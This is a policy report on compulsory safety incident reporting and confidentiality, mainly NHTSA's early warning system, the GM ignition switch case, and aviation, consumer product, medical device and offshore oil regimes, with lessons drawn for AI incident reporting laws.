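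Garland answered that the tyre makers' reading had the same fault, since it worked only if the judges ignored the four words. He also suggested two possible purposes for the clause. Section 30167(b) sets out when the Secretary must disclose information on her own initiative but does not clearly bar her from doing so in other cases, and the clause may add that bar for early warning data. Or the clause may simply confirm that a section written in the 1960s applies to data that companies first had to report 34 years later. Neither purpose is compelling, and Garland admitted that the court could not know what Congress had in mind, but judges can more easily accept a redundant sentence than delete words from a clear one.

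The legislative history gave the tyre makers some support. During the House debate, Representative Edward Markey described the bill as making the new information confidential unless the Secretary found that disclosure would help ensure public safety. Representative Billy Tauzin agreed, but neither mentioned FOIA. In the Senate, John McCain strongly disagreed with claims that the bill would restrict the release of information, and he cited the House exchange as proof that it would not.

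Finally, the tyre makers warned that raw data would mislead people. A claim that a defect killed someone is only an allegation, and the public might treat the number of claims as the number of deaths caused by defects. Garland replied that this was a policy argument "addressed to the wrong audience", because only Congress could change the law. He also noted that the Exemption 4 question was still pending and not before the court.

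### What is secret and what is open

The appeals court's ruling ended NHTSA's suspension of early warning data releases. During the litigation, the agency had withheld even the data that its own rules left open to disclosure, so the public saw no early warning reports in the system's first five years.

NHTSA's *Notice of Date for Submission of Requests for Confidential Treatment* (2008), which appeared six days after the decision, gave companies until 27 August to request confidentiality for past reports of deaths and injuries, property damage claims and light-vehicle production. For later reports, they had to ask each time they filed. A company that marked its electronic file as confidential still had to send NHTSA's Chief Counsel a written request. Without that request, the agency could release the data.

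The 2007 rule and the 2008 notice together produced this result:

| Data | Status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of consumer complaints | Secret | Competitive harm; companies might collect less |
| Counts of warranty claims | Secret | Competitive harm; companies might cut warranties |
| Counts and copies of field reports | Secret | Competitive harm; engineers might write less candidly |
| Production of trucks, buses, motorcycles, trailers, child seats and tyres | Secret | Competitive harm |
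| Lists of "common green" tyres | Secret | Competitive harm |
| Production of light vehicles | Open unless a company wins an individual request | Already public |
| Reports of deaths and injuries | Open unless a company wins an individual request, except for the last six characters of the vehicle number | No class determination; privacy covers the six characters |
| Counts of property damage claims | Open unless a company wins an individual request | No class determination |

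Counts of property damage claims are public and counts of complaints are secret, though both are broken down by model and component. The seriousness of the events does not fully explain this difference. The argument that disclosure would lead carmakers to collect less data applies less well to claims, because a carmaker can close a complaint line but cannot stop people from suing.

The categories also apply only to early warning data. NHTSA still publishes complaints that drivers send to it directly and releases information about its investigations and recalls. Many of the individuals who objected to the rule had thought it would end both practices.

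### The Supreme Court changes the test

In June 2019 the US Supreme Court abandoned the competitive harm test that NHTSA had relied on. The case, *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, began when a South Dakota newspaper asked the Department of Agriculture how much individual shops received through the food stamp programme. The newspaper won in the lower courts, which found that disclosure would not cause the shops substantial competitive harm. The supermarkets' trade association appealed to the Supreme Court and won.

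Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the majority that nothing in FOIA's text required competitive harm, and he criticised the *National Parks* court for relying on legislative history. The majority gave "confidential" its ordinary meaning, which covers information at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether information is protected without that assurance. Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by two colleagues, would also have required genuine harm to the owner's economic or business interests.

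The decision brought the test for compulsory reports close to the *Critical Mass* test for voluntary ones. It makes most of NHTSA's 2007 reasoning about early warning data unnecessary and the agency's conclusions easier to defend. NHTSA now has to show that companies keep the data private, rather than predict what a rival would do with warranty counts or how a carmaker would change its warranties. The 2007 record contains plenty of evidence of that privacy. General Motors did not give even its own suppliers full access to its warranty data. The class determinations themselves provide the assurance of privacy.

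The new test could also threaten access to the data that are now open. A tyre maker might argue that its injury claims are confidential too, because it always keeps them to itself. NHTSA could answer that nobody submits these data under an assurance of privacy, because it has told companies since 2003 that it may release them unless the companies obtain an exception. Whether that answer is sufficient depends on whether information must be submitted under such an assurance to count as confidential, which the Supreme Court left open.

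Harm still matters, because since 2016 FOIA has allowed an agency to withhold most exempt information only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects. In *Seife v. Food and Drug Administration* (2022), the federal appeals court in New York held that, for Exemption 4, the harm must be to the commercial or financial interests of the company that supplied the information. NHTSA's old findings on competition may therefore still be useful, although the agency no longer has to show "substantial" competitive harm.

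### What a drafter of an AI law can take from the case

FOIA applies only to federal agencies. California, New York and Illinois avoided the TREAD Act's problem by expressly exempting incident reports from their own public records laws. The case matters more to Congress, because the pending AI bills would send reports to the Department of Commerce.

A federal law meant to keep reports from the public should therefore name FOIA. The TREAD Act's drafters referred to another section instead, and it took almost eight years to establish the effect of that choice. A 2009 amendment made the rule stricter, so that a new statute counts under Exemption 3 only if it specifically cites that exemption. The broad reading would therefore fail today even if Congress removed the four words on which the tyre makers lost.

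A law meant to keep some facts public has to be just as explicit. After *Argus Leader*, a bill that did not mention disclosure would leave AI developers in a strong position to argue for secrecy, because most can show that they customarily keep the details of their failures private. Congress could prevent this by listing the items the agency will publish, such as the company's name, the date and the kind of harm. A developer could not then claim that it had supplied those items in confidence.

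NHTSA's division of the data is a starting point for that list. The agency discloses claims of death and injury by default and withholds engineers' accounts of what failed. An AI incident report would usually contain both kinds of information, so the form should separate them. Otherwise officials would have to redact each report before releasing any of it.

The argument from volume hardly applies to AI incident reports. NHTSA had to handle four filings a year from each of 500 companies, while an AI office would hear from a small number of developers, probably not often, so it could judge requests for secrecy one at a time. It should not withhold everything in the meantime, because other developers may need to know about a new kind of failure within days.

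The fear that companies will collect less data also applies to AI developers, though in a different form. A developer that searches its logs thoroughly will find more incidents, so it would look worse in a published ranking by number of incidents. NHTSA had to rely on secrecy to encourage companies to collect data because Congress had barred it from requiring them to keep records. Congress could let an AI office require records, which would make the office less dependent on secrecy, but no record-keeping rule can make an engineer write candidly about a colleague's mistake.

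Finally, a statute should set rules for releasing data while its meaning is in dispute. NHTSA never granted blanket protection to death and injury reports, and two courts rejected the tyre makers' claim that the TREAD Act did so, but the reports stayed secret while they argued it. Congress could require an agency to release the listed facts on a fixed date unless a court orders otherwise. A company would then have to persuade a judge to get the same delay.

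## Did early warning reporting find defects sooner?

No published study appears to measure whether early warning reporting brought defects to light sooner, though NHTSA credits the reports with influencing some recalls. The best-documented case, a faulty ignition switch in General Motors (GM) cars, offers mixed evidence. An early warning analyst flagged a problem with one of the cars in March 2007, but GM did not begin its recall until February 2014.

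### What would count as proof

The reports worked if NHTSA or manufacturers found defects sooner because of them. A rise in recalls would not prove this, because recalls also rise when companies sell more cars, build worse ones or fear larger fines. The TREAD Act, which created the reports, also raised the maximum fines.

A researcher could compare how long defects took to go from first failure to recall before and after reporting began in 2003. The 2009 rule change exempted most companies that built between 500 and 5,000 vehicles a year from full quarterly reporting, so a researcher could also check whether their recalls then came later than those of companies that still had to report. The most direct method would be to trace each recall back to the first sign of trouble and note whether it came from a driver's complaint, an early warning report or the company's own tests.

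NHTSA has not published such a tracing exercise. In its 2023 report to Congress, it suggested a future study of which data sources most often give the first signal of a defect. Twenty years after reporting began, the agency apparently could not say how often early warning reports gave that first signal.

### What the studies measured

In 2006 NHTSA began evaluating the system with help from the Volpe Center, a research centre within the Department of Transportation (DOT). Volpe reported in January 2008 that copies of field reports from sources other than dealers were the most important data, because they could give a specific technical reason to investigate. It reached no conclusion on whether NHTSA's statistical tests worked. According to the DOT Office of Inspector General (OIG), Volpe had limited its review out of concern over how much information it would have to demand from the agency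 and the manufacturers. By 2015 no other outside body had reviewed the tests.

NHTSA has made only modest claims for early warning reporting. In its *Supporting Statement for 49 CFR Part 579*, written in about 2008, it credited the data with influencing one significant child seat recall and one tyre recall. It added that some other investigations had influenced recalls, without saying how many. NHTSA (2025) repeated this general claim, again without a figure. The system is cheap, costing manufacturers an estimated $8.7 million in 2006, so a few recalls that prevented deaths could justify it, but only if those recalls would otherwise have come later or not at all.

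In 2015 NHTSA said that 1,060 investigations over the previous decade had led to 1,889 recalls of more than 129 million vehicles and items of equipment. These larger figures do not isolate the effect of early warning reports, because the investigations also drew on complaints that drivers sent directly to the agency. The OIG's auditors described these complaints as NHTSA's main source for finding defects.

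On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into burn injuries after side air bags inflated, citing eight complaints from owners and four early warning reports of death or injury. The early warning reports strengthened the case for investigating, but the agency might have acted on the complaints alone. Some of the complaints and reports may also describe the same events. Damavandi and Astvansh (2024), in *Unveiling Regulatory Operations*, expect the two sources to overlap, with the complaints arriving first.

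Economists have only recently had the data to study such questions. Astvansh, Ball and Josefy (2022) wrote that researchers understood little about how long manufacturers take to decide on a recall, mainly because nobody had assembled usable data. They compiled a record of 2,120 recalls by 27 carmakers between 2009 and 2018. Damavandi and Astvansh then linked early warning data to 628 investigations that NHTSA opened between January 2009 and May 2021, including those that ended without a recall. Both datasets start about six years after reporting began, so neither allows a comparison with the years before. The system is also harder to evaluate because researchers outside the agency can use only the public part of the early warning data.

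Two studies by the economist Yong-Kyun Bae address related questions. *Information Transmission and Vehicle Recalls*, written with Benitez-Silva, used data from 2007 to 2010 to examine how the wording of recall letters affects the share of owners who have their cars repaired after a recall. Bae's other paper found that manufacturers tend to delay recalls of more dangerous defects until NHTSA opens an investigation. Once it did, recalls came sooner for less dangerous defects and took longer for defects that could kill. If this is right, early warning reports could save time by persuading NHTSA to investigate sooner, but Bae did not test whether they do.

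### The General Motors ignition switch

The ignition switch in several small GM cars could slip from "run" to "accessory" or "off" when the driver's knee knocked the keys. This shut off the engine, cut the power assistance to the steering and brakes, and kept the air bags from inflating in a crash. From February 2014 GM recalled 8.7 million vehicles in the United States, including the Chevrolet Cobalt and the Saturn Ion. By June 2015 GM's compensation fund had accepted claims for 114 deaths. The Regulatory Review's *Reforming Automobile Defects Investigations* puts the toll at 124 or more.

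The Secretary of Transportation asked the OIG what NHTSA had known. The OIG found that between 2003 and 2013 GM had sent the agency about 15,600 copies of field reports on the recalled models and about 2,000 reports of death or injury, about 90 of which involved at least one death. Drivers had also sent 9,266 complaints. These totals cover every kind of problem with the cars, so they do not show how often the switch failed.

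Some of the documents described the fault exactly. In June 2005 a Cobalt owner sent NHTSA a copy of her letter to GM, which explained that a dealer's service manager had turned the switch by hitting her keychain with his knee. "This is a safety/recall issue if there ever was one," she wrote. But the same fault appeared under a different heading almost every time:

| Date | Document | Filed under |
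|---|---|---|
| September 2003 | A driver's complaint that a Saturn Ion shut off when a knee hit the keys | Headlight switch, and "unknown or other" |
| March 2005 | A GM employee's field report of a Cobalt that stalled on a highway for the same reason | Engine and engine cooling |
| February 2007 | A GM bulletin about keys turning by accident | Steering |
| May 2007 | A GM employee's field report on a Pontiac Solstice | Electrical system |
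| By June 2007 | GM's report of a fatal Cobalt crash in Wisconsin | None of the listed systems |

NHTSA's contractors chose the headings for the driver's complaint, and GM chose the other headings. Calvin Scovel, the Inspector General, told senators that GM's choices may have masked trends (*NHTSA's Efforts To Identify Safety-Related Vehicle Defects*, 2015).

The Wisconsin crash gave NHTSA its best chance to find the defect. A state trooper who studied the wreck searched the agency's public website and found five complaints that 2005 Cobalts had switched off while moving, three of which mentioned a knee or leg touching the keys. The trooper concluded that the ignition switch had probably moved to "accessory" and prevented the air bags from inflating. GM passed the trooper's report to NHTSA in June 2007. An early warning analyst and an air bag investigator both reviewed the file, and neither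 recorded the trooper's explanation. The investigator noticed that the car's data recorder showed the switch in "accessory", but blamed the air bags' failure to inflate on the long delay between the first and last impacts.

NHTSA's own crash investigators had also named the switch as a possible cause in an April 2007 report. They said they sent the report to the Office of Defects Investigation, but that office told the auditors its staff had not reviewed it.

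By then the early warning system had flagged the car. In March 2007 an analyst reported a trend of air bags failing to inflate in Cobalts. Staff met GM to discuss it but did not ask the company to follow up. In September a screener, whose job was to look for problems worth investigating, proposed investigating the Cobalt and the Ion, citing 29 crashes, 11 injuries and four deaths.

A panel turned the proposal down in November and did not record its reasons. Staff later said the panel thought the air bags had not deployed because the drivers were not wearing seat belts and the cars had left the road. The air bag investigator had also argued that complaints about the two models were no more frequent than for similar cars. NHTSA's head of enforcement, who was not at the meeting, told the office's director that the proposal looked like "one we want to jump on". The office decided to monitor the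 problem and gave the task to the screener who had written the proposal, but the screener left in 2008 and nobody took over.

In 2011 NHTSA compared 22 models with possible air bag problems. The Cobalt ranked fifteenth by drivers' complaints, but fourth for deaths and second for injuries in the manufacturers' early warning reports. The agency took no action, but this is still the strongest evidence in the system's favour, because the reports ranked a dangerous car much higher than the complaints did.

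A year later GM began sending most of its documents in a newer Microsoft Word format, which NHTSA's software for sorting field reports could not read. The auditors found 13 field reports on Cobalt air bags from 2012 and 2013 that may have involved the switch. Staff had read only one of them before the recall, and did not notice until afterwards that the software could not read the files.

An investigation in 2007 might have brought the recall forward by six years. About 70 percent of the investigations NHTSA opened in 2011 and 2012 ended in a recall. But in 2007 its staff had not connected the air bags to the switch, so they might have investigated the wrong part. The auditors did not examine whether GM had told NHTSA everything it knew, so the case shows how the agency used the reports it had, but is little evidence of how much a fully candid company could have added.

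### Failures of analysis

In 2015 NHTSA had four people working on early warning data: two analysts, a statistician and an engineer. Manufacturers sent about 166,000 copies of field reports in 2006. At that volume, each person would have had to read more than 160 every working day, so the agency relied on software to choose the ones worth reading.

NHTSA used four statistical tests on the counts, but it had not consistently established a base case, meaning the results to expect when nothing is wrong. A single car model can generate 1,000 counts a quarter. If a test flags any count so unusual that chance alone would produce it one time in a hundred, it would flag about ten of them even if the car were perfectly safe. An analyst who doesn't know to expect about ten flags can't tell whether twelve suggest a defect.

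The auditors found other basic problems. The developer of one test said the test should always give the same result for the same data in the same order, but staff told the auditors that results varied between runs and that managers did not see this as a problem. The staff who interpreted the scores said they had no training in statistics.

The component codes made the counts even less useful. When a manufacturer asked which of the 24 codes to use for a fault, NHTSA let the company decide, because its staff believed that detailed guidance would require a new rule. Staff said some manufacturers avoided the word "fire" in field reports and wrote "strange odor" instead. The heads of the investigating divisions considered the counts of little use.

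Four of the eight screeners who proposed investigations said they were less likely to rely on early warning reports because the information was months old. They turned to drivers' complaints instead, but one employee did the first review of all of these. NHTSA received nearly 78,000 complaints in 2014, and the employee usually judged each one within seconds and passed on about a tenth.

Lack of expertise was probably the biggest problem in the GM case. Better codes and tests might have made the Cobalt stand out sooner, but it already stood out in March 2007. Officials then rejected the proposal because they misunderstood when the air bags should inflate, and in 2015 three screeners assigned to air bags still had no training in them. An office that received AI incident reports would have far fewer to read, but it would need staff who understood how the models and their safeguards work.

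### Failures of reporting

In October 2014 Honda, which the auditors did not name, told NHTSA that it had left about 1,700 claims of death or injury out of its early warning reports. Two NHTSA employees had called Honda in late 2011 or early 2012 to ask why its early warning data did not match the deaths and injuries reported in connection with an air bag recall. Honda never fully explained the mismatch, and NHTSA took no enforcement action until the company disclosed the omissions. NHTSA then required Honda to describe its reporting procedures and hand over the supporting documents for outside audits of its reporting.

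NHTSA took longer to act against a maker of recreational vehicles. It discovered in November 2004 that the company was not filing the required data but did not open an investigation until September 2014. The company blamed poor internal communication and a software failure. The director of the Office of Defects Investigation told the auditors that the office relied on an "honor system". The office had the legal power to inspect companies' early warning records, but officials said it had never done so.

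Other figures suggest the problem may have been wider. The Safety Record's *Elective Warning Reports Redux* describes a letter from two senators that compared how often carmakers reported deaths and injuries. GM filed one report for every 1,524 vehicles it sold between 2004 and 2013. Chrysler filed one for every 4,167 between 2004 and 2008, and one for every 8,329 between 2009 and 2013. Ferrari had never filed one. Some of the difference may come from the kinds of cars each company sells and how often their owners sue. NHTSA could not tell how much, because it did not check the reports against the companies' records.

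NHTSA looks for defects partly by comparing similar cars, so when a company under-reports, its own cars look safer and those of companies that report honestly look worse.

Some companies deliberately hid information. Toyota forfeited $1.2 billion for concealing defects from NHTSA, according to 2014 DOT OIG testimony. From 2000 onwards, the air bag supplier Takata gave carmakers falsified test data that disguised a design flaw. It pleaded guilty to fraud in January 2017, and a year later NHTSA estimated that the recalls covered 37 million vehicles (DOT OIG). By January 2023, ruptured Takata inflators had killed 24 people in the United States and injured more than 400.

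Early warning reporting was poorly suited to catching Takata's defective inflators. As a parts supplier, Takata had to report only claims and notices of deaths, and no early warning category covers test results. Carmakers owed fuller reports, but Takata had deceived them too. The system could therefore detect the defect only after inflators had begun to hurt people. Reports triggered by harm would similarly leave out what a frontier developer had already learned from testing its own models.

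One of NHTSA's 24 ideas from 2023, a list of safety problems that companies are evaluating internally, would come closer to filling this gap. A company willing to falsify tests could also leave a problem off the list, but the omission would be a second offence and would leave a record for investigators to check.

### Would public data have helped?

NHTSA put the public part of the early warning data, including the death and injury reports, online on 10 September 2008, according to Claybrook's *Federal Government's Release of Early Warning Data on Autos Is Victory* (2008).

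The Wisconsin trooper's investigation is the best argument for publication. Using one wrecked car and a public database of complaints, the trooper linked the switch to the air bags' failure to inflate. NHTSA's own staff failed to make that link even when they had the trooper's report. Other outsiders also had the motive and skill to look. By April 2006, a lawyer for the family of another Cobalt driver had shown GM expert opinions that the air bags should have inflated.

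The open data were not enough by themselves, however. NHTSA's 2011 ranking of the Cobalt drew on complaints and death and injury reports, so an outsider could have produced much the same list from public records. The recall still took almost three more years. Those records do not describe what happened. The two GM employees' field reports did, but the rule that keeps field reports secret was finalized in October 2007, a month before the panel rejected the Cobalt proposal. If the reports had been publicly searchable, a lawyer with a client injured in a Cobalt could have looked for "key" and "knee".

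Disclosure might have made employees less candid, as NHTSA feared. But these two were describing their own experience as drivers, and the record does not show whether publicity would have deterred them. Secrecy meant that few people outside the agency could correct NHTSA's mistakes, though it did not cause them.

Public records have also helped to expose missing reports. Safety Research & Strategies, a consultancy that publishes The Safety Record and often criticises NHTSA, discovered in February 2013, 20 months before Honda's admission, that two manufacturers had not reported some death and injury claims (The Safety Record's *Inspector Agrees with SRS*, 2015). Anyone who knows of a lawsuit can check in the open data whether the company reported it, but nobody outside NHTSA can check a secret count this way.

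Takata is a harder case for publication, since no early warning report contained the false tests.

### What changed after 2015

NHTSA accepted all 17 of the auditors' recommendations and promised to carry them out by June 2016. It had completed 12 by November of that year, according to a letter to the Senate from DOT OIG (2016). Several addressed failures in the GM and Honda cases:

- NHTSA gave manufacturers a template for field reports.
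- Its staff began checking each quarter's early warning data against other safety data, to find companies that left things out.
- Supervisors had to reassign a problem under monitoring when the person responsible left.
- The new risk matrix set out when a problem should lead to an investigation.
- Drivers could attach photographs and police reports to their complaints.

Four of the five unfinished recommendations concerned the quality of early warning data and the statistical tests. The auditors had asked NHTSA to work out which test scores were significant enough to act on. The agency concluded that its data could not support such criteria, and it hired outside experts to assess its methods. If NHTSA was right, better statistics could not fix the weakness in the counts.

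NHTSA's 2023 study rated counts of complaints and field reports least effective and accounts of individual events among the most effective. An AI incident report would normally describe one event, so it would resemble the more effective kind. NHTSA also estimated that, even after its proposed changes, it would receive details of fewer than 10 percent of the warranty claims, complaints and other records that could give an early sign of a defect.

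The defects office grew after 2016 but did not open more investigations. DOT OIG's *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023) reports that the office's staff rose from 54 in 2016 to 88 in 2021, while it opened an average of 17 preliminary evaluations (the first stage of an investigation) a year, compared with 18 before. The number of investigations understates the office's work, because manufacturers often agree to a recall in discussions before an investigation opens. In 2019 NHTSA oversaw 966 recalls and opened 88 investigations of all kinds.

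Investigations were also slow, which limited how much time an early warning could save. The auditors examined 27 investigations from 2018 and 2019, and 26 had missed the agency's deadlines. Preliminary evaluations in that group had been open for an average of 617 days, against a target of 120. In a sample of eight from 2021, preliminary evaluations averaged 296 days, but seven of the eight were late and half were still open when the auditors counted.

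The new system for ranking problems also had gaps. The auditors found that 41 percent of the records lacked a priority score, including some that alleged fires and fuel leaks. They made 12 recommendations, and NHTSA agreed fully with ten. None of the 22 audit reports that DOT OIG issued between October 2025 and March 2026 concerned NHTSA, according to its *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026).

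## What happened in other industries that made reporting compulsory and kept it partly secret?

Confidentiality increased reporting in aviation, where pilots and air traffic controllers had feared punishment or publicity. In consumer products, it helped keep parents uninformed for more than a year about a baby sleeper that US officials had linked to 17 deaths. With medical devices, it kept millions of injuries and malfunctions out of the database that doctors could search. There is less evidence from offshore drilling and automated driving. No published study appears to show that confidentiality makes companies, rather than individual employees, report more.

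| Regime | What the law requires people or companies to report | Who sees individual reports | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU aviation | Events that endangered an aircraft or a person, or could have | Aviation regulators and accident investigators in every member state | Yearly totals and trends |
| US consumer products | Defects and hazards in products on sale | Consumer Product Safety Commission | Nothing from the company's report, with four exceptions |
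| US medical devices (summary reports, until 2019) | Injuries and malfunctions | Food and Drug Administration | Nothing in the public database |
| US offshore oil | Failures of equipment that controls wells | Bureau of Transportation Statistics | Yearly totals |
| US automated driving | Crashes | NHTSA | Everything except up to three fields |

### Aviation: protecting the person who reports

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a hill, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same hill. United warned its own pilots but had no channel for warning TWA's. *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a talk by a director of Denmark's aviation authority, traces the first US reporting system to that crash.

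Under the voluntary Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), a pilot who reports an unintended violation within ten days can avoid a fine or a licence suspension, provided that the violation involved no crime or accident and the pilot has had no other violation in the past five years. NASA removes the names from the reports and adds many of them to a database that anyone can search.

Europe made aviation incident reporting compulsory and keeps more of the information secret. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), which has applied since November 2015, requires pilots, engineers, air traffic controllers and ground staff to report significant safety events within 72 hours, normally to their employer. The employer then has 72 hours to tell the authorities. If the employer's analysis finds a risk, it must send them preliminary results within 30 days of the first report and,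 in principle, final results within three months.

Regulators and accident investigators across the EU can search all the reports in a central repository, and officials must leave personal details out of it. Airlines and manufacturers may request extracts, but they normally receive only anonymised or aggregated information about anything other than their own equipment or operations. Each country must publish a yearly safety review with totals and trends, and may also publish anonymised reports.

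The regulation also bars authorities and companies from using a report to assign blame or liability, and bars employers from punishing staff on the basis of what they reported. These protections do not cover wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk. National criminal law also still applies, so a pilot who files a report could still be prosecuted.

#### What the European reports achieved

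The European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021) found that the repository received just over 200,000 reports in 2015 and 291,458 in 2019. Air traffic also grew, so the Commission's contractor forecast how many reports would have arrived without the regulation, and the actual number was higher. Reports were also about 10 percent more complete.

The authorities were less successful at using the reports. The Commission saw no improvement in analysis or follow-up, and national officials complained that collecting and processing reports left them little time for either. At a workshop, 23 of 25 industry representatives said it was unclear what happened to reports after they submitted them. Eleven countries had failed to designate the body that is supposed to protect people who report.

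Accidents fell from 3.5 to 1.3 per million flights after the regulation took effect, but the Commission drew no firm conclusion about how much the regulation contributed. It estimated that the benefits were 1.14 times the costs. If the true benefits were about an eighth smaller, the regulation would only break even.

The European figures are also weak evidence about the effect of confidentiality. A 2003 EU directive had already called for compulsory, confidential and non-punitive reporting. The later regulation strengthened those protections, but it also standardised forms, widened the duty to report and created new voluntary channels.

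#### The Danish reversal

Denmark provides a better test because disclosure changed before reporting did. In 1997 the country's freedom of information law forced the aviation authority to reveal the contents of occurrence reports. According to Christensen, the authority received half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996. Disclosure also led accident investigators, in another part of government, to stop giving the authority supplementary information.

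In 2001 the Danish parliament voted unanimously to change the law on incident reporting in civil aviation. Reporting became compulsory, it became illegal for officials to disclose reports, and prosecutors could no longer use a report against the person who had filed it. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) describes a rise of more than 75 percent in reports of flight safety events over the first two years. The Danish aviation authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002 and averaged about 3,700 a year up to March 2007.

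The 2001 law introduced compulsory reporting, secrecy and immunity together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the rise. The fall in 1998 is stronger evidence that secrecy matters, since Christensen mentions no other change at the time. But it is a single drop in one small country, measured by the authority that wanted the new law.

Dekker and Laursen, who study aviation safety, describe the same pattern more broadly. They write that reports increased hugely in every system that became confidential, and fell dramatically or almost stopped where contributors faced exposure, for example in court. But the two works they cite for the increase are studies of Danish air traffic control, so their evidence partly overlaps with Christensen's.

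### Consumer products: a warning that named no product

US manufacturers must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) when they learn that a product may have a defect that creates a substantial hazard, or may pose an unreasonable risk of injury or death. Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act then limits what the commission can tell the public. It may disclose a company's report only in four circumstances:

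- it has sued the company;
- it has accepted the company's plan to correct the problem;
- the company agrees;
- the commission publishes a finding that public health and safety require disclosure.

Before releasing information that identifies a company, the commission must normally let the company comment, even if the information came from another source. It must also take steps to ensure that the information is accurate and fair, and the company can ask a court to block the release. Since 2011 the commission has published reports from consumers in a separate online database, but it may not add the reports that companies must file.

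The Rock 'n Play, a sloping baby sleeper from Fisher-Price, shows what these limits can do. According to *Infant Deaths in Inclined Sleepers* (2021), a staff report from the House Committee on Oversight and Reform, Fisher-Price and the commission both knew of injuries and deaths as early as 2012. The commission first expressed concern to the company in February 2018, after reports of 15 deaths. Within days its own count had reached 17, and a senior official wrote to colleagues in alarm that they needed to discuss it.

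Fisher-Price told the commission that it knew of 14 deaths, but denied that the sleeper was defective or had contributed to any of them. On 31 May 2018 the commission warned parents that babies had died in inclined sleepers and advised them to use the restraints. The warning did not name Fisher-Price or the Rock 'n Play, so parents who owned the sleeper could not learn from it that their model was involved in these deaths.

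The secrecy ended by accident after the commission sent injury data to Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products and publishes a magazine, in early 2019 and forgot to remove the manufacturers' names. The commission asked the magazine to destroy the data, but it refused. Its reporters found at least 29 deaths linked to the Rock 'n Play and asked the commission for comment on 1 April.

That same day the commission gave Fisher-Price 24 hours to respond to a draft warning that named the product. The warning came out on 5 April. A week later Fisher-Price recalled the sleeper, having sold 4.7 million of them. The committee's staff found no sign that either side had planned a recall before the magazine called.

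#### How much of the delay came from secrecy

Section 6(b) was probably one of several causes. Robert Kaye, the commission's head of compliance, told the committee that three things had come together in spring 2019: more deaths, the accidental disclosure, and early results from a study of how babies move in inclined sleepers. The commission had ordered the study because it thought the evidence in 2018 was too weak to prove a hazard. Fisher-Price had presented calculations that babies were less likely to die in the sleeper than in a cot. The commission rejected these calculations but could not yet refute them.

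The law also allowed the commission to act faster than it did. The commission could shorten the usual notice period if public health required it, and it did so in April 2019, when it released a warning that named the product four days after contacting the company. Officials might have tried this a year earlier instead of issuing the vague alert of May 2018, but a company's right to sue made that risky. Public Citizen's *Submitted Testimony on Infant Product Safety Protections* argues that the threat of litigation leads the commission to issue vague warnings or none.

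NHTSA keeps most early warning counts secret too, but it can name a car whenever it opens an investigation. David Friedman, a former acting head of NHTSA, said that the freedom to share what it knew had helped the agency call for the recall of Takata's air bags, and that the CPSC lacked that freedom.

Publicity did not end the use of inclined sleepers either. In a 2020 survey of 376 childcare centres in three states, one in ten of those that looked after babies still used them. By January 2023 eight babies had died in the Rock 'n Play after the recall, according to CPSC's *Eight New Deaths in Rock 'n Play as Tragedies Mount* (2023), and the total number of deaths had passed 90.

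### Medical devices: the second database

Medical device manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days when a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report malfunctions that would be likely to do so if they happened again, which makes many near misses reportable. The FDA posts these reports in its public MAUDE database, which doctors and researchers search for signs of safety problems.

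From 1997 the FDA let some companies bypass that database. If the agency already understood a device's problems well, the manufacturer could ask to send periodic summaries of injuries and malfunctions instead of individual reports. Companies still had to report each death individually. The summaries saved FDA staff from reading thousands of nearly identical accounts, but the agency did not add them to MAUDE, so each exemption hid a device's most common failures from the public.

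In March 2019 Christina Jewett, a reporter at Kaiser Health News, showed how large this second collection had become. The FDA had exempted about 100 devices, and companies had used the summaries to report at least 1.1 million incidents since 2016. One of the devices was the surgical stapler, which closes tissue inside the body. In 2016 MAUDE received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while the summaries contained nearly 10,000 malfunctions, so a surgeon who checked the public database saw less than 1 percent of that year's reports.

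That month the FDA told doctors it had received more than 41,000 individual reports about staplers and staples between January 2011 and March 2018, including 366 deaths. In June it ended the programme and published the old summaries, which covered 5.7 million incidents since 1999. In 2021 it moved surgical staplers for internal use into a stricter regulatory class.

Nobody knows how many injuries earlier publication would have prevented. A malfunction report does not establish whether the stapler or the surgeon was at fault, and a reader cannot calculate a failure rate from 10,000 malfunctions without knowing how many operations used staplers. Even so, earlier publication would have given surgeons a reason to ask questions.

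The FDA kept reports secret for a different reason than Denmark did. The law already required the reports, so the agency had not promised confidentiality to obtain them. It wanted to reduce paperwork, which it could have done without secrecy. The programme that replaced the summaries still lets companies group similar malfunctions, though not injuries or deaths, and the FDA publishes the grouped reports in MAUDE.

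### Offshore oil: reports that bypass the regulator

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and began the largest marine oil spill in US history. The *blowout preventer*, a stack of valves on the seabed that should have sealed the well, failed. In 2016 the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, which regulates offshore drilling, began requiring oil companies to report failures of this equipment within 30 days and investigate the causes. It later extended the rule to certain safety valves on producing wells. Companies must also tell the equipment's manufacturer, so that the firm best able to fix a design fault learns of it.

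Companies send their reports to SafeOCS rather than to the regulator. SafeOCS is run by the Bureau of Transportation Statistics, an agency with no power over oil companies. A federal law on statistical confidentiality lets the bureau use the reports only for statistics. It cannot release them under FOIA or give the regulator a version that identifies the company, and an employee who knowingly discloses one faces up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. The regulator and the public have to rely on the bureau's yearly reports.

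This is the strongest protection in any of the five regimes, but it covers only some incidents. Companies must still tell the regulator immediately about deaths, fires and losses of well control. Offshore drilling thus has separate systems for learning and for accountability, as Wei and Heim suggest, with equipment failures reported to the statisticians and serious accidents to an agency that can punish.

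The yearly reports list hundreds of failed components. Crews found most of them during inspection, testing or maintenance, when the preventer was not controlling a well. These reports can reveal a weak part before anyone needs it in an emergency, as the programme's designers hoped.

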